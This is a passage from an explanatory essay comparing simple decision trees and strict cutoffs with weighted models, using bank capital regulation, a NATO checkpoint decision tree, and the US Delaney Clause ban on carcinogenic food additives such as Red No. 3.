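Later tests have mostly found that trees perform nearly as well as weighted models. Fischer and colleagues (2002) studied 253 children with pneumonia to decide who should get a particular kind of antibiotic. Their tree recommends it only if the child has had a fever for more than two days and is older than three. It identified 72% of the children with the relevant infection, compared with 75% for a scoring system based on logistic regression. Phillips and colleagues tested trees on ten data sets, including heart disease and breast cancer, and found that they predicted new cases about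 as well as regression and random forests. Both studies measured accuracy on existing records, whereas PERC was tested on patients whose care depended on the result.

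## How have strict limits worked in banking, checkpoints and food law?

Researchers can test a hospital alarm against thousands of recorded deaths and emergencies. Bank supervisors, soldiers and food regulators have much less data, because large banks rarely fail, attackers rarely drive up to checkpoints, and researchers don't deliberately give people suspected carcinogens. Missing a real threat can be disastrous, and the people a rule constrains often have reasons to evade it.

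### Which banks will fail?

A bank's capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before lenders and depositors lose anything. Regulators can set a minimum for it in two ways, both non-compensatory. A risk-weighted ratio divides capital by a weighted sum of the bank's assets, with lower weights for safer ones. A leverage ratio divides capital by total assets, so every asset counts the same.

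The first international agreement on bank capital, Basel I (1988), used a few fixed risk weights, such as 100% for corporate loans and 50% for mortgages. Capital had to be at least 8% of the weighted total. Basel II (2004) let banks estimate the risks with their own models, and a large bank eventually made hundreds of thousands of calculations or more.

*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021, first published by the Bank of England in 2014) examines which measures would have predicted bank failures in the 2008 crisis. The study covers 116 banks in 25 countries, each with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. By the end of 2009, 42 had failed. Governments rescued most of these before they defaulted, so the definition of failure involves some judgment.

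At the cutoff that best separated failed banks from survivors, the leverage ratio flagged 74% of the failed banks and 35% of the survivors, a gap of 39 percentage points. The risk-weighted ratio had a gap of only about 22 points at its own best cutoff, although its weights were supposed to make it more accurate.

They then built a fast-and-frugal tree from four measures, using economic reasoning to choose the order and the exits:

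1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? If so, raise a red flag.
2. If not, is the market value of the bank's shares below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? If so, raise a red flag.
3. If not, does the bank have less than $177 billion of wholesale funding, which comes mainly from other financial institutions and can vanish quickly? If so, clear it.
4. If not, are its retail loans more than 1.4 times its retail deposits? If so, raise a red flag, and otherwise clear it.

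The four-question decision tree gives the Swiss bank UBS a red flag at the first question because its leverage ratio was 1.7%. UBS looked healthy on the second and fourth measures, which a regression would have weighed against the low ratio. UBS later needed a large rescue. The tree clears the American bank Wachovia at the last question, but Wachovia failed, partly because it held many risky mortgages, which none of the four questions covers.

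| Rule | Failed banks flagged | Survivors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio alone | 74% | 35% |
| Tree with four questions | 82% | 50% |
| Tree without the wholesale funding question | 87% | 63% |

Among 42 banks that failed and 74 that survived, the four-question tree catches about three more failing banks than the leverage ratio alone, but wrongly flags about 11 more sound ones. The tree is better only if missing a failing bank is more than about three times as bad as a needless warning. Most supervisors would probably accept that trade-off, since a warning leads only to a closer look.

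These scores are for the same banks that supplied the cutoffs. Aikman and colleagues also compared trees with logistic regression out of sample, using a random 70% of the banks for each training set. The regression beat an algorithm-built tree that used the same four measures, but the algorithm's tree tended to win when they left out wholesale funding. Their own tree did slightly better than the algorithm's in both comparisons.

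That last result is less impressive than it looks, because the economists knew how the crisis had unfolded when they ordered the questions. They had also picked the measures partly for their performance on the full set of banks, which makes both the trees and the regression look better than they are. All 42 failures came from the same crisis, so randomly dividing the banks can't show how either method would do in the next one.

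### Why a leverage limit can outlast risk weights

Weights that a bank estimates from recent history fall in good times. Aikman and colleagues measured this effect by simulating losses on a typical large British bank's corporate loans, using company default rates from 1920 to 2011. In their version of the Basel II approach, the bank estimated default rates from the previous five years and held enough capital that, in theory, it would run short only once in 1,000 years. In the simulation, it ran short about once in 100 years. After several calm years its estimates fell, which lowered its required capital and left it with too little to cover the next wave of defaults.

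Under both fixed-weight schemes, capital never ran short for the portfolio as a whole. One scheme, Basel I, gave every corporate loan the same weight and so worked like a leverage limit on this portfolio. The other set weights by credit rating. Both required about 50% more capital than the model did, but the rating-based scheme still did better than the model when the researchers scaled it down to the model's average level of capital.

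The model did better than Basel I on the riskiest loans. Its capital fell short in 6% of years, compared with 30% under Basel I, but it required far more capital. The researchers had also removed the small minimum that the real rules set for default estimates. Adding minimums at half the long-run default rate ended the shortfalls on all but the riskiest loans, and estimating from about 20 years of data brought the model close to its target. The weighted model therefore did much better with a strict minimum than without one.

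The main objection to simple limits is that banks respond to them, and the simulation did not model this. Suppose a bank has $8 billion of capital and must keep capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. It can hold up to $100 billion of ordinary corporate loans, which are weighted at 100%, or $500 billion of top-rated ones, which Basel II's standard table weights at 20%. With the top-rated loans, its leverage ratio is 1.6%, and a 2% loss on them would wipe out its capital.

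A leverage limit of 4% would cap the bank's lending at $200 billion. On its own, that limit would allow all $200 billion to go into very risky loans, which the bank has a reason to choose because they pay more interest for the same capital. If both limits apply, the risk-weighted limit restrains a bank that prefers risky loans, and the leverage limit restrains a bank whose loans only look safe. Aikman and colleagues recommend a leverage limit as a complement to risk weights for similar reasons. Trapanese's *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty and systemic risk* describes the final Basel III agreement as a step towards simpler rules.

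Some evidence suggests that a limit can also make a measure less useful as a warning. The leverage ratio predicted failure less well among American banks, which, unlike most others, already had to meet a leverage limit before the crisis. Banks may have met the limit by taking risks that the ratio did not count. Another possibility is that the limit worked, leaving fewer banks with the very low ratios that make failure easy to predict.

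Aikman and colleagues reply that banks will game any rule that costs them money, and that supervisors can spot this more easily when the rule is simple. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

### Vehicles approaching a checkpoint

NATO soldiers in Afghanistan had to decide within seconds whether an approaching car carried a suicide bomber. Their guidelines listed five steps to use in order "if time and circumstances permit": shout, show a weapon, fire a warning shot, fire at the grille or tyres, and destroy the vehicle. The guidelines did not specify when to move to the next step. In close air support, senior officers approved each use of force, and new orders helped to reduce civilian deaths from 359 in 2009 to 187 in 2011. Deaths in incidents where individual soldiers had to decide stayed at around 40 a year.

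*On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research* (Keller and Katsikopoulos, 2016) covers 1,060 reports of checkpoint incidents from 2004 to 2009. Seven were suicide attacks. In the other 1,053, soldiers killed or injured 204 civilians. The soldiers had relied almost entirely on whether the vehicle slowed, stopped or moved aside when they signalled. This cue did not help them prevent any of the seven attacks.

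The researchers proposed a tree instead, based on interviews with German military instructors and experienced soldiers:

1. Does the vehicle have more than one occupant? If so, treat it as civilian.
2. If the driver is alone, does he ignore signals to stop? If so, treat the vehicle as hostile.
3. If he complies, is there another sign of a threat, such as a match with an intelligence report? If so, treat the vehicle as hostile, and otherwise as civilian.

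The first question is based on the experts' view that attackers are too valuable to the insurgents to send two in one car. That question alone would have settled 84% of the incidents.

This tree was not compared with a weighted model. The reports of the seven attacks described the damage but recorded only one useful cue, that the attacker was alone. A model fitted to them would have classified every lone driver as hostile, and one fitted to the other reports would have classified nobody as hostile. But scarce data do not rule out a score based on expert judgment. A score that gives 2 points for a lone driver, 1 for ignoring signals and 1 for another threat sign, and raises the alarm at 3, reproduces the tree exactly. The tree's advantage is that a soldier usually needs to check only one thing.

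To estimate the effect on civilians, Keller and Katsikopoulos applied the tree to the 1,053 incidents without an attack. They counted one casualty for every vehicle the tree classed as hostile and none for the rest.

| Vehicle | Incidents | Actual casualties | Estimate with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several occupants | 890 | 183 | 0 |
| Lone driver, ignored signals | 74 | 10 | 74 |
| Lone driver, complied, no other threat sign | 85 | 8 | 0 |
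| Lone driver, complied, another threat sign | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 1,053 | 204 | 78 |

The estimated fall of 62% is retrospective, since no soldier had used the tree in these incidents. But the researchers built the tree before they obtained the reports, so they did not fit it to these cases.

The two counting assumptions err in opposite directions. One casualty per flagged vehicle is probably too many, because soldiers could still start with a warning shot, and 78 such vehicles led to 13 casualties in the actual incidents. Zero for every cleared vehicle is too few, because a soldier may still fire at a car full of people that will not stop. Even with the high count for flagged vehicles, the tree would reduce casualties unless about two-thirds of the 191 casualties in cleared vehicles still happened.

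Most of the remaining risk would fall on lone drivers who missed or misunderstood a signal. In the table, they accounted for 10 of the 204 actual casualties and 74 of the 78 estimated ones. How soldiers respond to a classification therefore matters as much as the tree. Incidents that went no further than warning shots led to about one casualty per 22 incidents, compared with one per three when soldiers shot at the vehicle and about three per two when they fired to destroy it. Shooting at vehicles made drivers comply hardly more often than warning shots did, so the researchers advise soldiers not to go beyond warning shots with a vehicle that the tree clears.

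Much less is known about whether the tree would stop attackers. All seven were alone, so the first question would not have cleared them, but the reports do not show whether the other two questions would have caught them. Seven cases are also weak evidence that attackers usually travel alone. Even if a third of all attackers travelled with someone else, seven in a row would all be alone about 6% of the time. Insurgents who learned the rule could also put a second person in the car. Keller and Katsikopoulos answer that the army could then adapt the tree to the new data, but those data would include at least one successful attack.

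### A ban on anything that causes cancer

American food law has a much stricter limit. The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed for food additives in 1958 and for colourings in 1960, bars any additive found "to induce cancer in man or animal", however small the risk or great the benefit. The ordinary test for an additive is a "reasonable certainty of no harm", under which regulators weigh how much people consume, what else they are exposed to and the safety margin.

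Regulators twice tried to read an exception for trivial risks into the clause, and the courts refused both times. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that Congress had meant the clause to be "extraordinarily rigid". In 1992 another court rejected a similar exception that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had introduced for pesticides in 1988.

Under the clause, pesticide residues on raw food did not count as additives, so regulators could weigh the pesticides' risks against their benefits to the food supply. Residues in processed food did count if processing had concentrated them. A trace of a carcinogen could therefore be legal on fresh fruit but illegal in dried fruit, even if the total amount was the same.

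The strict rule could also make food less safe. According to *Resolving the Delaney Paradox* (1996), an article in the magazine *Resources*, some new pesticides seemed safer and left smaller residues than the old ones, but the EPA would not approve them if they showed signs of causing cancer. The older products stayed on sale because the agency could withdraw them only by proving an "unreasonable risk". The EPA could also approve a pesticide with other harmful effects while having to reject a carcinogen that posed less danger.

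Better instruments made the clause stricter without a change in the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* (1998) notes that laboratories could by then detect some residues at parts per trillion. Supporters argued that the public did not want carcinogenic pesticides in food, however small the risk. They treated avoiding these chemicals as a protected value, meaning one they refused to trade off.

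After the 1992 ruling, the EPA prepared to cancel many pesticides, including fungicides that fruit growers depended on. In 1996 Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which moved all pesticide residues out of the clause and under the "reasonable certainty of no harm" standard. For cancer, the House committee expected the EPA to keep its existing limit of a one-in-a-million lifetime risk.

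Benefits can still justify a higher residue, but only for an existing approval and if the pesticide prevents a greater risk to consumers or a serious disruption of the food supply. Even then, the lifetime risk may be no more than twice the safe level. The 1996 law replaced a limit of zero with a small positive one, and allowed limited weighing of benefits up to a second limit. The Delaney Clause still applies to other additives.

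### Red No. 3

The clause's most recent target is Red No. 3, a dye that gives sweets, cakes and some medicines a cherry colour. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew approval for the dye after consumer groups petitioned it to apply the clause. Food manufacturers have until January 15, 2027 to remove the dye, and makers of oral medicines have another year.

The evidence came from two studies in which male rats on high doses developed thyroid tumours. According to the agency's order in the Federal Register (2025), the dye appears to act through a hormone to which rodents are much more sensitive than people. Tests found no cancer in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. The highest estimated human intake was less than a hundredth of the dose that had no effect on male rats' thyroid hormones.

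FDA (2025) said in its public notice that the way Red No. 3 causes cancer in male rats does not occur in humans, and that claims of a risk to people "are not supported by the available scientific information". In its order, the agency also found that the dye met the ordinary safety standard. It still withdrew its approval "as a matter of law", because the Delaney Clause does not let negative studies outweigh a positive one.

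The ban therefore offers consumers no known health benefit, by the FDA's own assessment. The loss is also small, because the dye only adds colour and the FDA estimates it is less widely used than other certified colours. Pesticides protect crops, which helps explain why Congress exempted them from the clause and left colourings under it.

### Getting round a limit, and enforcing it

How easily people can defeat a cutoff depends on how much they lose by changing the cue. An insurgent group would have to risk a second member to pass the checkpoint tree. A bank can often satisfy a leverage limit by swapping safe assets for risky ones, which may even raise its profits. A dye maker can't change how rats react, but the Delaney Clause probably discourages it from retesting an approved dye, because a new study can lead to a ban but never lift one.

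Banks can game weighted scores too, by improving whichever component is cheapest to change until they reach the required total. Separate limits force them to meet every limit. A bank that uses internal models can also favour estimates that lower its capital requirement.

Strict rules are easier for outsiders to enforce. The groups that petitioned against Red No. 3 only had to show that it had caused cancer in an animal, not that it endangered people. When a commenter asked for an advisory committee, the FDA refused because it said the finding required no scientific judgment. The same petition would probably have failed under a weighted standard, and it should have, given the agency's evidence.

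Clear rules still depend on someone applying them. In 1990 the rat tumours led the FDA to end its approval of Red No. 3 in cosmetics and in medicines applied to the skin. It left the separate approval for food in place, so the dye remained legal in food for another 35 years.

A limit is also easy to explain. A supervisor can tell a bank's managers that their leverage ratio is 1.7% and the cutoff is 4.1%, whereas they might dispute the weights behind a regression's estimate. Aikman and colleagues still want judgment to remain central, and a supervisor who looks into a red flag can decide that the bank is sound. The Delaney Clause doesn't allow such a review. At a checkpoint there may be no time for one, and a false alarm can kill a driver, so the decision tree starts with the question that clears most vehicles.
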